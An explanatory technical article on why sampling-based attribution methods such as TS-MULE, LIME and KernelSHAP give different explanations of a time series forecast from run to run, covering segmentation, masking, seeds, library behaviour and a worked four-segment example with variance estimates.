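# Why sampling-based explanations of time series models vary from run to run, and what to do about it

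## How TS-MULE and similar methods explain a forecast

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the hourly level of fine particles in a city's air. A forecasting model takes a window of recent measurements and estimates what comes next. The window may hold one series or several, such as pollution, temperature and wind, and the output may be one future value or many. To explain the output, one must first choose a single number to explain, such as the forecast for the next hour. Many forecasters are now neural networks, which compute that number using a very large set of weights learned from past data. Anyone with the model file can read the weights, but they do not form rules a person could follow.

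Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021) proposed TS-MULE, a method for explaining individual time series forecasts. It hides randomly chosen parts of the input window, records how the forecast changes, and fits a simple model to the results to give each part a score. Because the parts are chosen at random, a second run can return different scores for the same forecasting model and window. Someone who has to defend the forecast to a customer or regulator then has two different explanations for it.

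Each of these scores is an attribution, a measure of how much one part of the input contributed to one output of the model. The explainer is the procedure that computes attributions, and is separate from the model being explained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such procedures, distinguishes attribution from interpretability and causal effect. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can predict or audit a model's behaviour from its structure. A causal effect is what would happen if someone intervened on a feature in the world. A high attribution for last night's pollution readings means that the forecast depended on them, but it does not show whether last night's pollution causes today's.

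Most of the explainers discussed here descend from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced. LIME treats the model as a black box, only sending inputs and reading outputs, so the same code works on any model, including one that the analyst can reach only through a web interface. Its premise is that a part of the input contributed little if hiding it barely changes the output. But two stretches of the window may carry the same information, so that hiding either alone changes nothing while hiding both changes the output a great deal. LIME therefore hides many different combinations of parts and then works out the contribution of each. It explains the model's behaviour only near one input, because a feature that matters to the model in general may be irrelevant to this forecast, and vice versa.

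### A TS-MULE run, step by step

The explainer first cuts the window into segments, which are groups of consecutive time steps that it keeps or hides together. This saves a lot of work, because a window of 24 steps has about 16.8 million combinations of kept and hidden steps, while the same window in four segments has 16. It also makes the result easier to read, since a single hourly reading seldom means much by itself. However, the cuts may fall in the wrong places, and most of what Schlegel and colleagues added to LIME concerns where to put them.

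*Uniform* segmentation cuts the window into pieces of equal length, and any remainder goes to the end. *Exponential* segmentation uses lengths that grow as powers of e (roughly 1, 3, 7 and 20 steps) and adjusts the last one to fit. In a 24-step window, the final segment covers more than half the steps, so the most recent readings all share one score.

Two further schemes use the matrix profile, which lists the distance from each short subsequence of the series to the most similar subsequence elsewhere in the series. The distance is low for recurring patterns and high for unusual ones. *Slopes* segmentation cuts where the matrix profile changes most steeply. A variant sorts the profile's values first and cuts at the largest jumps. *Bins* segmentation divides the range of distances into bands and groups neighbouring steps that fall in the same band. Because subsequences overlap, a step can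 belong to two bands, in which case bins-min assigns it to the lower band and bins-max to the higher.

*SAX* segmentation uses the measured values rather than the matrix profile. It replaces each value with a letter for the band it falls in, starting with three bands (low, middle and high), and treats each unbroken run of one letter as a segment. It then adds bands until the number of segments is close to the number the user requested.

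After the series is divided into segments, the explainer draws masks. A mask is a list with one number per segment, 1 for "keep" and 0 for "hide". A random number generator produces the masks, so a rerun tries different ones. Accounts of LIME differ on how the draw works. Ribeiro and colleagues first pick at random how many pieces to keep and then pick which ones. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, describe the draw as uniform over all masks, which is the same as tossing a fair coin for each segment. The choice of method changes how often nearly complete and nearly empty windows appear, and therefore the result the procedure converges to.

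A forecasting network needs a number in every position, so the explainer fills hidden segments with a replacement value. TS-MULE offers zero, an inverted version of the series, and the mean. None of these is inherently neutral. Zero, for example, is an ordinary reading in a series rescaled to have mean zero, but a sudden drop to freezing in a raw series of Celsius temperatures. Schlegel and colleagues object to an earlier method that overwrote readings with random noise, because inputs unlike the training data can change a model's output arbitrarily, and the same objection applies to long stretches of zeros.

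Next, the explainer sends each masked window to the model and records the forecast. This step usually takes the most computation, since a thousand masks require a thousand forecasts. Each masked sample also gets a kernel weight, which is larger when fewer segments are hidden, so that windows resembling the original count for more. In Tan and colleagues' version, a sample with h hidden segments has weight exp(−h/σ²), where the user sets the kernel width σ. When σ is small, the weight falls very fast as h increases.

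The explainer then fits a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the network near this one window. The surrogate is linear in the mask:

g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

with one term per segment. The explainer chooses the coefficients to minimise the weighted squared error

Σ w(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²

over the sampled masks, where f(z) is the network's forecast under mask z and w(z) is the kernel weight. LIME implementations commonly add a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. The coefficient bᵢ is the attribution of segment i, the amount by which keeping that segment raises the forecast, averaged in a particular way over what else is visible.

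Finally, every time step receives the coefficient of its segment, so a chart of 24 bars from a four-segment run contains only four different scores. *PAX-TS* (2025), which presents a rival method, criticizes TS-MULE for scoring segments where single time steps would be more useful, and for "random results with high variance".

Schlegel and colleagues tested whether the scores pick out readings that matter to the model. They overwrote the highest-scoring time steps with zeros and compared the growth in forecast error with the growth after changing random positions. A ratio above 1 means that the attributions beat random guessing. On road traffic data with a window of 72 steps, slopes segmentation reached 3.39 for a convolutional network and 9.29 for a recurrent one. It reached only 0.18 for the third network, and they suspect this was because that network's forecasts were much poorer. Uniform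 segmentation did well on the shorter, 24-step windows. The code repository, dbvis-ukon's *Time Series Multivariate and Univariate Local Explanations (TS-MULE)*, accordingly recommends uniform or bins-min for short windows and slopes for long ones. Schlegel and colleagues report only one ratio for each combination, with no spread over repeated runs, so a small gap between two segmentations may be due to chance.

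### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's kernel weight is a reasonable guess, and another reasonable guess would give other attributions. A second family of explainers starts from a definition of the right answer and derives the weights from it. The definition comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a joint profit among players who contributed to it in different combinations. For a forecast the segments are the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when the set S of segments is visible and the rest are hidden. The Shapley literature calls S a coalition; it is the same thing as a mask. Segment i's marginal contribution to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and in general it depends on which other segments are already in S. The Shapley value of segment i, with d segments in total, is the weighted average

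φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out segment i, and |S| is the number of segments in S. An equivalent description is easier to remember. Reveal the segments one at a time in a random order, note how much the output moves when segment i appears, and average over all orders.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The scores plus the model's output for a fully hidden input must equal the model's actual output (local accuracy). A feature missing from the original input must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination of features, that feature's score must not fall (consistency). LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values,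 so LIME violates local accuracy, consistency, or both.

Computing the formula directly takes a forecast for every one of the 2ᵈ coalitions. That is easy for four segments and hopeless for forty. Lundberg and Lee's way round it, KernelSHAP, rests on a fact about regression: a linear surrogate fitted to all masks has the Shapley values as its coefficients, provided that a mask with |z| segments kept gets the weight

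w(z) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|) )

where C(d, |z|) is the number of masks that keep |z| of the d segments. With four segments, each mask that keeps one or three of them has weight 1/4 and each mask that keeps two has weight 1/8. So the weighting differs in shape from LIME's. Nearly empty windows count as much as nearly full ones, because a segment revealed on its own is as informative about its contribution as a segment taken away from the complete window. For the all-hidden and all-kept masks the formula divides by zero, which gives infinite weight. In practice KernelSHAP turns these two masks into exact constraints: the intercept must equal the all-hidden forecast, and the scores must sum to the difference between the two.

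The regression still needs all the masks to be exact, but KernelSHAP uses only a sample. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) analyses a form of the method that draws masks with probability proportional to w(z), gives every drawn mask equal weight in the fit, and solves the least-squares problem under the two constraints. The result is an estimate of the Shapley values. An explainer's target value is the attribution it would return with unlimited samples. KernelSHAP's target values are the Shapley values, while those of TS-MULE depend on how it draws masks, which kernel weight it uses and how strongly it penalises large coefficients.

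Both also depend on how segments are hidden. The output v(S) can come from a single constant replacement, as in TS-MULE, or from an average over background data, a set of other series that supply values for the hidden segments. Sarpong and Commey describe a third option, which averages the model's output over series that match this one on the visible part. This keeps the inputs realistic but is hard to estimate. Each choice defines a different function v with its own Shapley values, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that changing the background data also changes the quantity being estimated. Two analysts who use different replacement values may therefore disagree no matter how many samples they draw.

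KernelSHAP needs little change to work on sequences. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a recurrent network that scores bank account activity for fraud. The masks hide whole events in an account's history, or whole features across all events, and replace the hidden values with each feature's average in the training data. Each additional event doubles the number of possible masks, so TimeSHAP prunes long histories. It works backwards from the latest event until everything older has a negligible joint attribution, then treats that older part as one segment. For sequences that the network flagged as fraud, this left about a tenth of the original length. Like the matrix profile in TS-MULE, the pruning determines the segments, but it does so using the model's own outputs.

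### Three properties called stability

In work on explanation, "stability" can mean at least three properties, so a claim that an explainer is stable means little unless the reader knows which one was tested.

Run-to-run variation is the difference between an explainer's results when it is rerun with the same model, input and settings. It can come only from the explainer's own random draws, so a deterministic explainer has none. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, covers this under "consistency", the principle that identical inputs should have identical explanations.

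Another question is whether similar inputs get similar explanations. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) measures this by comparing how far the explanation moves with how far the input moved, for inputs close to the original. In its two-dimensional illustration, LIME and SHAP gave steady attributions for a linear classifier and widely varying ones for a small neural network. Some of that variation may be correct, since the explanation should change if the model responds sharply to a small change in the input. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, call this criterion "continuity" and list it separately from agreement between reruns, but "stability" is still used for both. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, cite earlier definitions based on similar inputs and then use the same word for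 reruns. The two are also easy to confuse in an experiment, because if a sampling explainer draws new random masks for a window and for a slightly altered copy, the explanations will differ even where the model treats the two windows alike.

A new run can also mean retraining the model. Two networks trained on the same data from different model seeds (the numbers that start the random parts of training) can forecast equally well yet rely on different parts of the window. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) isolated this effect in text classifiers by training 200 copies per task, changing only the seed. They kept the copies whose accuracy did not differ significantly and explained them all with a deterministic method, so that no variation could come from the explainer. When a particular first name marked each class, the copies'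 explanations agreed almost perfectly. When one class was marked only by the absence of a name, the average correlation between explanations for texts of that class fell to around 0.7. Changing an explainer's sampling would not remove this disagreement, because the models themselves differ. Hwang and colleagues separate the two sources of variation by first varying the explainer seed with the trained model fixed, then varying the model seed with the explainer setting fixed.

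Passing the rerun test doesn't show whether an explanation is right, because a program that printed the same scores for every window would also pass.

### A four-segment example

An invented forecaster small enough to work out by hand makes these definitions concrete. The explainer has cut its window into four segments, and with constant replacement values the forecast depends on the mask as

f(z) = 10 + 4z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃z₄

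The forecast is 10 when all segments are hidden and 19 when all are visible. Segment 1 always adds 4 and segment 2 always adds 2. Segments 3 and 4 add 3, but only when both are visible. This is an interaction, an effect that depends on two or more segments together and that no sum of separate scores can reproduce.

The Shapley values follow from the random-order description. Segments 1 and 2 raise the output by 4 and 2 wherever they come in the order. Segment 3 raises it by 3 if segment 4 is already visible and by 0 otherwise. Segment 4 comes before segment 3 in half of all orders, so segment 3 raises the output by 1.5 on average, and by symmetry so does segment 4. The values 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.5 sum to 9, the output's full increase from 10 to 19.

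An ordinary linear fit to all 16 masks, with equal weights, gives the same four coefficients. To see why, rewrite the interaction as

3z₃z₄ = 1.5z₃ + 1.5z₄ − 0.75 + 3(z₃ − ½)(z₄ − ½)

Over the 16 masks the last term averages zero and is uncorrelated with every segment, so the fit leaves it out. The intercept comes to 9.25. The two surrogates agree on the attributions, then, but not on the forecasts they imply:

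| Segments kept | Forecast f(z) | Equal-weight linear fit | 10 plus Shapley values of kept segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 19 | 18.25 | 19 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 16 | 16.75 | 17.5 |
| 1, 2 | 16 | 15.25 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 10.75 | 11.5 |
| none | 10 | 9.25 | 10 |

The equal-weight fit is off by 0.75 on all 16 masks. The Shapley version is exact when segments 3 and 4 are both visible or both hidden, and too high by 1.5 when only one is visible.

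The two sets of attributions coincide because the equal-weight fit gives the same total weight to masks with segment 4 visible and masks with it hidden. A kernel weight makes these totals unequal. If the weight falls by a factor of e with each hidden segment, as in the kernel of Tan and colleagues with σ = 1, masks with segment 4 visible carry about 73 per cent of the total weight. A fit to all 16 masks then gives segments 3 and 4 a coefficient of about 2.19 each, while segments 1 and 2 keep their 4 and 2.

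## Where chance enters a run, and what fixing the seed does

A computer generates random numbers with a fixed formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, and a program that takes a new seed for each run gets a new sequence. Fixing the seed therefore makes an explanation repeatable only if that seed controls every step that uses random numbers.

### Random and deterministic steps in TS-MULE

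Of the four steps into which Schlegel and colleagues divide a run, only the creation of masks involves chance.

Segmentation follows fixed rules, so every scheme, from uniform to SAX, cuts a given window in the same places each time it runs with the same settings. Changing the settings moves the cuts and therefore changes the attributions.

The three replacement values (zero, inverse and mean) are also determined by the settings and the series. Random noise, which some other explainers offer as a replacement, would add a second source of chance. A trained forecaster normally returns the same number for the same input, unless dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, is left on. The surrogate fit also has no randomness once the masks, forecasts and kernel weights are given.

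How much the attributions vary depends on how many masks the explainer draws and how likely it is to hide each segment. Schlegel and colleagues report neither number in their paper and do not mention a seed, and the front page of the dbvis-ukon repository gives none of the three. Anyone who publishes TS-MULE attributions should look up these settings in the installed code and report them.

Other libraries' defaults vary too much to serve as a guide. Captum's *KernelShap*, part of a toolkit for explaining neural networks, uses 25 samples. The image version of LIME in Euranova's *lime* uses 500 and hides each piece with probability 0.5. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries*, from another explanation toolkit, keeps only about a tenth of the series in each mask. It defaults to 1 sample, which is just the original series because the code always sets the first mask to "keep everything". The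 user has to choose a larger number to get an explanation.

### Chance in the TS-MULE quality score

The test that Schlegel and colleagues used to compare segmentations involves a further random draw, because it measures the damage from overwriting the top-scoring readings against the damage from overwriting random ones. Let E₀ be the forecaster's error on the original dataset, E_top its error after the first change and E_rand its error after the second. Then

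score = |E_top − E₀| / |E_rand − E₀|

The random positions therefore affect the denominator, and the random masks affect the numerator through the attributions. Suppose E₀ is 100 and overwriting the top readings raises it to 130. If overwriting random positions raises it to 110, the score is 3. If another random draw raises it to 105, the score is 6, although neither the forecaster nor the explanations have changed. The score is most sensitive when random overwriting barely raises the error, because the denominator is then close to zero. Errors averaged over a whole dataset vary less than errors on one window, so the score may vary much less in practice than in this example. Averaging E_rand over, say, twenty random overwritings would make the denominator more stable with little extra computation, since it needs no new explanations.

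Because the score uses absolute values, a drop in error also counts the same as an equal rise. If overwriting the top readings lowered the error from 100 to 70, the score would again be 3, even though the forecasts improved without those supposedly important readings.

Schlegel and colleagues introduced the division because segmentations differ in how many readings they mark as important. An earlier version of the test overwrote readings above the 90th percentile of the attributions, which is about a tenth of the window if every reading has its own score. But in a 24-step window with four equal segments, the top segment covers six steps, a quarter of the window. Dividing by a random change corrects for this only if the random change overwrites the same number of readings, and the paper does not report how many it overwrites.

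### Random draws in other explainers

Kernel SHAP samples masks at random only when there are too many to evaluate them all. SHAP, the most widely used Python library for Shapley values, allows it 2,048 model evaluations by default, plus two for each feature. With 11 features there are 2,046 masks besides all-kept and all-hidden, so it uses every one, but with 12 there are 4,094 and it has to sample. At the default setting, a window cut into 11 or fewer segments should therefore get the same scores in every run, provided the replacement values do not change.

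SHAP also provides Permutation SHAP, which draws random orders of features instead of masks. It goes through each order forwards and then in reverse, and averages the changes in the output. Drawing different orders does not always change the result. In the four-segment example, whichever of segments 3 and 4 comes second in the order gets the full 3 going forwards and 0 in reverse, so every order gives both segments 1.5.

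Background data can introduce a different kind of chance, because an explainer that picks its background rows at random gets a new target value with each new set. Some software does this automatically. When the user supplies no background data, the R package described in ModelOriented (2025) picks 200 random rows from the data it is explaining, if there are that many. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), that library did not log a message when it cut down a background set until version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, and the message has the level "INFO", which Python does not display by default. Summarising the background by clustering can also involve chance. Hwang and colleagues note that K-means, the clustering method they used, takes a seed for its starting points.

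Some explainers for time series alter the readings without hiding segments. TSLime, in the AIX360 toolkit, can use a block bootstrap, which builds altered series by moving short blocks of readings around. In its demonstration, TSLime explains a temperature forecast made from 120 hours of seven weather variables. It scores the last 40 hours of each variable, so the surrogate has 280 weights, and it draws 10,000 altered series to estimate them.

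The forecaster may also be random. Dai, Bader and Gysi (2026), in *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*, describe how the forecasting library Darts can express uncertainty either by drawing many possible futures from the predicted distribution or by returning the parameters of that distribution directly. If the number to be explained is an average over 100 drawn futures, the same masked window gives a slightly different output each time, and the explainer cannot separate this noise from the effect of the mask. Explaining a directly predicted quantile, such as the median, avoids the problem.

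The table lists what each explainer draws at random and which seed controls it. Two entries are variants of Kernel SHAP. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers* documents a wrapper around the SHAP library's code, and RAPIDS's *KernelExplainer* runs on GPUs.

| Explainer or forecaster | Random draws | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| TS-MULE, Schlegel and colleagues | masks | none mentioned in the paper |
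| KernelExplainer, SHAP | masks, if too many to list | in the general parameter list but not in the signature; no effect on sampled masks in tests by Hwang and colleagues |
| PermutationExplainer, SHAP | feature orders | `seed` |
| SamplingExplainer, SHAP | feature orders and background rows | none named in the signature |
| KernelShap, Seldon | masks | `seed` |
| kernelshap for R, ModelOriented | masks and background rows | `seed`, for both since version 0.9.1 |
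| KernelShap, Captum | masks | no argument |
| KernelExplainer, RAPIDS | masks | `random_state` |
| TSLime, AIX360 | altered series | `random_seed` |
| LIMETimeseries, DIANNA | masks, and noise if chosen as the replacement | `random_state`, without effect |
| LIMETabularExplainer, Euranova | masks and generated data | `seed`, for the masks only |
| Darts forecasters, Dai and colleagues | possible futures, in sampling mode | separate from the explainer's seed |

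### What a seed repeats

Fixing the seed repeats one draw, including any error it has. In the four-segment example, a linear surrogate has five coefficients, so five suitable masks determine it completely. Suppose seed A draws the full window and the four masks that hide one segment each. The forecasts are 19, 15, 17, 16 and 16, and the fitted segment coefficients are 4, 2, 3 and 3. Suppose seed B draws the empty window and the four masks that keep one segment each. The forecasts are then 10, 14, 12, 10 and 10, and the coefficients are 4, 2, 0 and 0.

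Seed A will always give segments 3 and 4 a score of 3, and seed B will always give them 0. The target value is 1.5, so each seed is wrong by 1.5. Real samples are larger and rarely this lopsided, which makes the errors smaller, but a fixed seed still preserves them. It also hides them, because an analyst who uses only seed A sees no variation and may conclude that there is none.

Repeatability is useful even when the draw is inaccurate. A programmer looking for a bug needs to know that a changed result comes from changed code, and an auditor needs to reproduce a published chart.

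Fixing the explainer's seed also does not control how the model is trained. Klee and Xia (2025), in *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning*, retrained several forecasters ten times on the same retail data, changing only the model seed. For each forecast, they divided the standard deviation over the ten runs by the mean. For DeepAR, a recurrent network, the median ratio on Walmart sales data was 6.1 per cent, and a tenth of the forecasts had ratios above 19.2 per cent. For an ensemble of 12 models, these figures were zero and 4.8 per cent. Chronos, a pretrained forecaster, did not depend on the seed. A company that retrains DeepAR every week should expect its explanations to change even if it keeps the explainer seed fixed, because they describe a different model each week.

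### Why a seeded run can still change

Sometimes the seed argument does nothing. DIANNA's explainer for time series accepts a `random_state`, but a comment in the code describes it as an "unused variable", and the code passes no seed to the function that makes the masks. The latest documentation, DIANNA's *lime_timeseries*, still includes the argument in the signature. Setting and reporting a value for it does not make the result reproducible.

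The problem in SHAP's KernelExplainer is harder to notice because it depends on the number of features. Hwang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 masks. Three of their four datasets have at most ten features, so this covered every possible mask and no seed was needed. The fourth has 16 features and 65,536 possible masks, so the explainer had to sample, and the seed had no effect. Someone who tested the seed on a small problem would have seen identical results and trusted it on a large one. The release notes from version 0.44.0 to 0.52.0 list no fix. Hwang and colleagues also do not claim to have verified the seed of Permutation SHAP, so they do not attribute all the variation they measured to the background data, the part they controlled.

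A seed can also control only some of the random draws. The R package gained a seed argument in July 2025, but the seed did not control the random choice of background rows until a fix that September. Euranova's LIME for tabular data passes its seed to the component that draws the masks but not to the one that generates altered data.

If an explainer has no working seed argument, it probably draws from a global generator, which all the code in a program shares. Seeding that generator immediately before the call usually makes the run repeatable. However, Python's standard library, NumPy and PyTorch each have their own global generator, and seeding one does not seed the others. Any other code that draws from the same generator between the seeding and the call also changes the outcome. The AIX360 demonstration sets NumPy's global seed to 242 to pick a chart colour for each weather variable. TSLime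 has its own seed, 22. If it used the global generator instead, plotting an eighth variable would use up one more random number and change the attributions.

Running explanations in parallel can change a window's masks even when the seed is fixed. A program that explains thousands of windows may divide them into batches and send each batch to whichever worker process is free. Seldon's wrapper sets the seed in each process and numbers the batches so that results returned out of order can be put back in place. The numbering does not ensure that each window gets the same masks as before. If a worker keeps drawing from one random sequence, the masks for a batch depend on which batches that worker processed earlier. Computing a separate seed for each window, for example from its position in the dataset, avoids this. A January 2023 update to the R package removed a component and warned that this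 might affect seeding in parallel mode. The package did not handle this properly until it added the seed argument in 2025.

Upgrading a library can change the result even when the random numbers stay the same. Since version 0.47.0, SHAP's KernelExplainer by default selects ten features and gives the others a score of zero. Earlier versions selected features by a statistical criterion if they had covered less than a fifth of the possible masks, and otherwise kept every feature. After an upgrade, a window with 20 segments can therefore have half its scores set to zero. Version 0.44.0 replaced the routine that solves the regression, and version 0.52.0 corrected how Permutation SHAP calculates its number of evaluations. A 2025 update to the R package corrected an error in its kernel weights. ModelOriented describes the resulting differences as typically very small, and models whose interactions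 involve no more than two features were unaffected.

GPUs can produce small differences that no seed controls. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, the default in the RAPIDS explainer, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among many processing units, and some routines combine the parts in whatever order they finish. The differences usually appear around the sixth or seventh significant digit. They rarely matter for the scores, but they can reverse the order of two nearly equal segments or decide which segment takes the last of the ten places in SHAP's feature selection.

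For Shapley-based explainers, local accuracy provides a simple check on whether the model has stayed the same. The scores plus the output for a fully hidden input must add up to the same total in any two runs on the same model. When Hwang and colleagues compared some separate runs, the totals for one neural network differed by up to 0.216 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, while those for tree-based models matched except for rounding. They concluded that the background data alone could not explain the differences between those neural network explanations.

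The seed is easy to test with four runs of the explainer, each using as many segments as the real application. The first two runs share a seed, the third uses that seed in a new process, and the fourth uses a different seed. The first three results should agree up to rounding. The fourth should differ, unless the explainer has covered every possible mask or every draw gives the same answer, as happens with Permutation SHAP when the model has only simple interactions.

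Saving the masks and the model's outputs is safer for a permanent record than saving the seed, because the fit can be repeated from them without random numbers. A thousand masks over 20 segments are only 20,000 zeros and ones. The record should also include the library version, because repeatability under a fixed seed can depend on the implementation. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) recommends that every explainer come with a versioned description that distinguishes properties of the theoretical method from those of a particular implementation, since an implementation can lose properties that the theory guarantees.

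### Using the same masks for two explanations

A fixed seed can make comparisons more accurate. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its forecaster relies more on segment 3 than the old one. If each version gets its own random masks, part of the difference between the scores comes from the masks. Fixing the seed gives both versions the same masks, so the part of the error they share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

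Take the example forecaster as the old version, and let the new version have an interaction of 5z₃z₄ in place of 3z₃z₄. The target value of segment 3 rises from 1.5 to 2.5, so the true difference is 1. The two small samples from before give:

| Masks for the old version | Masks for the new version | Old score | New score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| B | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
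| A | B | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| B | A | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The difference is off by 1 with shared masks and by 4 with separate masks. In one of the separate-mask cases, it has the wrong sign.

For a given set of masks, the coefficients of an ordinary linear fit are weighted sums of the model's outputs, so subtracting the old scores from the new ones gives the same result as explaining a single function, the new forecast minus the old. If the two versions are similar, that function is small and so is the error in explaining it. If they differ only in how much segment 1 adds, the function is exactly linear and the error disappears, as long as the fit has no penalty and there are enough masks to determine the coefficients. This argument fails if feature selection keeps different segments for the two versions.

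Sharing masks can also make a comparison worse. If the new version had an interaction of −3z₃z₄, the true difference would be −3. Sharing sample A would give −6 and sharing sample B would give 0, while separate samples would give the correct −3. With a shared sample, the two versions' errors have opposite signs, so subtracting one estimate from the other adds the sizes of the errors. Opposite errors are less likely for two versions of one forecaster than for two unrelated models.

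The same reasoning applies to two windows explained with one model, but only if their segments correspond. They do under uniform segmentation, which cuts every window at the same places. With SAX or slopes, segment 3 may cover the early morning in one window and the afternoon in another, so there is little reason to expect similar errors.

Shared masks are more dangerous when the analyst wants a general conclusion from many windows. Suppose the model treats 500 windows exactly as in the example and the analyst explains them all with sample A. Segment 3 scores 3 and segment 2 scores 2 in every window, although their target values are 1.5 and 2. All 500 explanations contain the same error, so their agreement is not evidence that segment 3 matters more. With separate masks for each window, segment 3 would score too high in some and too low in others, and its average score would be much closer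 to 1.5.

Software can create this situation without the user noticing. The Shapley code in SystemDS, a machine learning system from Apache, prepares its masks in advance and can reuse them for each instance to save computation. Euranova's tabular LIME has a default seed of 1, so two teams that both leave it unchanged draw the same masks if they use the same number of features and samples. If their explanations agree, the agreement is little evidence that the number of samples was sufficient. A safer way to compare models is to draw, say, twenty sets of masks, use each set for both models, and look at the twenty differences. This keeps the benefit of sharing masks within each pair and shows how much the result depends on the draw.

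### Choosing the seed to get a preferred explanation

If different seeds give different explanations, whoever picks the seed can partly choose the explanation. Hwang and colleagues show a loan refusal for which two runs on the same model gave entirely different top three reasons. A lender could run the explainer many times and publish the version that raises the fewest questions. If a harmless-looking feature comes first in only 10 per cent of runs, the chance that it comes first at least once in 20 runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

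Publishing the seed does not expose this. An auditor who reruns the code with that seed gets exactly the published chart but cannot see the 19 runs that the lender discarded. An analyst can also make this kind of selection unintentionally, by rerunning the explainer until the result looks sensible. The explanation then confirms what the analyst already believed.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs as a distribution. In the lender's case, a reader who saw all 20 runs would learn that the harmless feature came first in about two of them. This works only if the lender cannot choose which runs to show, so the list of seeds has to be fixed before anyone sees a result. The lender can use the numbers 1 to 20, or the auditor can supply the seeds. If the recipient needs a single set of scores, the average over all 20 runs is better than any one run, and the range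 for each segment can be reported alongside it.

Someone who has to use a fixed list of seeds can still try six segmentations and three replacement values. These choices are deterministic, so the differences between them will never show up as variation between runs. To rule out selection, an organisation has to fix these settings in advance too, or report the results under each of them.

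## Why different random samples give different attributions

Fixing the seed hides the variation between runs but doesn't reduce it. The amount of variation depends mainly on how many masks the explainer draws and how far the model is from being additive. In an additive model, each segment adds the same amount to the forecast regardless of which other segments are visible.

If the model is additive, each masked forecast gives an exact equation in the same unknown coefficients. Any set of masks varied enough to determine those coefficients therefore gives the same attributions, regardless of the random seed or kernel weights. A linear autoregressive forecaster, which multiplies each past reading by a fixed number and adds the results, is additive when the replacement values are constants, so a surrogate fitted to it without a penalty would return the same attributions in every run.

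Neural forecasters usually contain interactions, so the surrogate cannot match most of the masked forecasts exactly, and its coefficients depend on which masks are in the sample. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) describes the same effect in ordinary regression. When the inputs are random and the true relationship is not linear, the slopes vary from sample to sample "even in the complete absence of error". This applies to explaining a deterministic forecaster, because the same masked window always gives the same forecast.

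### The variance of one attribution

The simplest case has uniform masks, no kernel weights and no penalty. The target values b₁, b₂, … are then the coefficients of a linear fit to all 2ᵈ masks. Let the misfit e(z) be the forecast f(z) minus the fitted value, and let s² be the average of e(z)² over all masks.

With a large sample, a segment's least-squares coefficient is close to the covariance between zᵢ and the output, divided by the variance of zᵢ. Under uniform masks, zᵢ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other segments, so its mean is ½ and its variance ¼. The estimate b̂ᵢ from n masks therefore misses its target by about

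b̂ᵢ − bᵢ ≈ (1/n) Σ 4(zᵢ − ½) e(z)

Only the misfit appears in the sum, because the surrogate reproduces the additive part of the forecast exactly. As zᵢ − ½ is always ½ or −½, each term is either 2e(z) or −2e(z). The terms average zero over all masks and have variance 4s². Averaging n independent terms divides the variance by n:

variance of b̂ᵢ ≈ 4s²/n, standard deviation ≈ 2s/√n

*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) gives the general version of this result, known as the sandwich formula, and adds that the estimates are approximately normally distributed in large samples. The general formula allows the misfit to be larger for some inputs than for others, but this unevenness does not affect the variance here because (zᵢ − ½)² is ¼ for every mask.

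The formula does not include the segment's own effect, so the estimate for a segment that takes part in no interactions varies as much as the estimate for one that does. The non-interacting segment's target value may be simple, but interactions among the other segments still disturb its estimate.

The 4 comes from hiding each segment half the time. If the explainer keeps each segment with probability p, the 4 becomes roughly 1/(p(1 − p)). Keeping a tenth of the series, as DIANNA's code does, gives about 11. The target values and s also change with p, so this is only a rough comparison.

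An analyst can estimate s from the surrogate's residuals, which are the gaps between the fitted and actual forecasts in the sample. A single run therefore gives some idea of how much the next one would differ.

### How often the ranking changes in the four-segment example

For the forecaster f(z) = 10 + 4z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃z₄, the linear fit's error is either +0.75 or −0.75 on every mask. So s is 0.75, and each of the four attributions has a standard deviation of 1.5/√n.

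Segment 2 has a target value of 2 and segment 3 a target value of 1.5. The errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated, so the difference between them has standard deviation √2 × 1.5/√n, or about 2.12/√n. With 25 masks this is 0.42, and the true gap of 0.5 is only about 1.2 standard deviations. The normal distribution then gives the chance that the ranking comes out wrong:

| Masks | Standard deviation of each score | Segment 3 above segment 2 | Segment 3 or 4 above segment 2 | Segment 3 above segment 4 |
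|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.30 | 12% | 20% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.075 | less than 0.001% | less than 0.001% | 50% |

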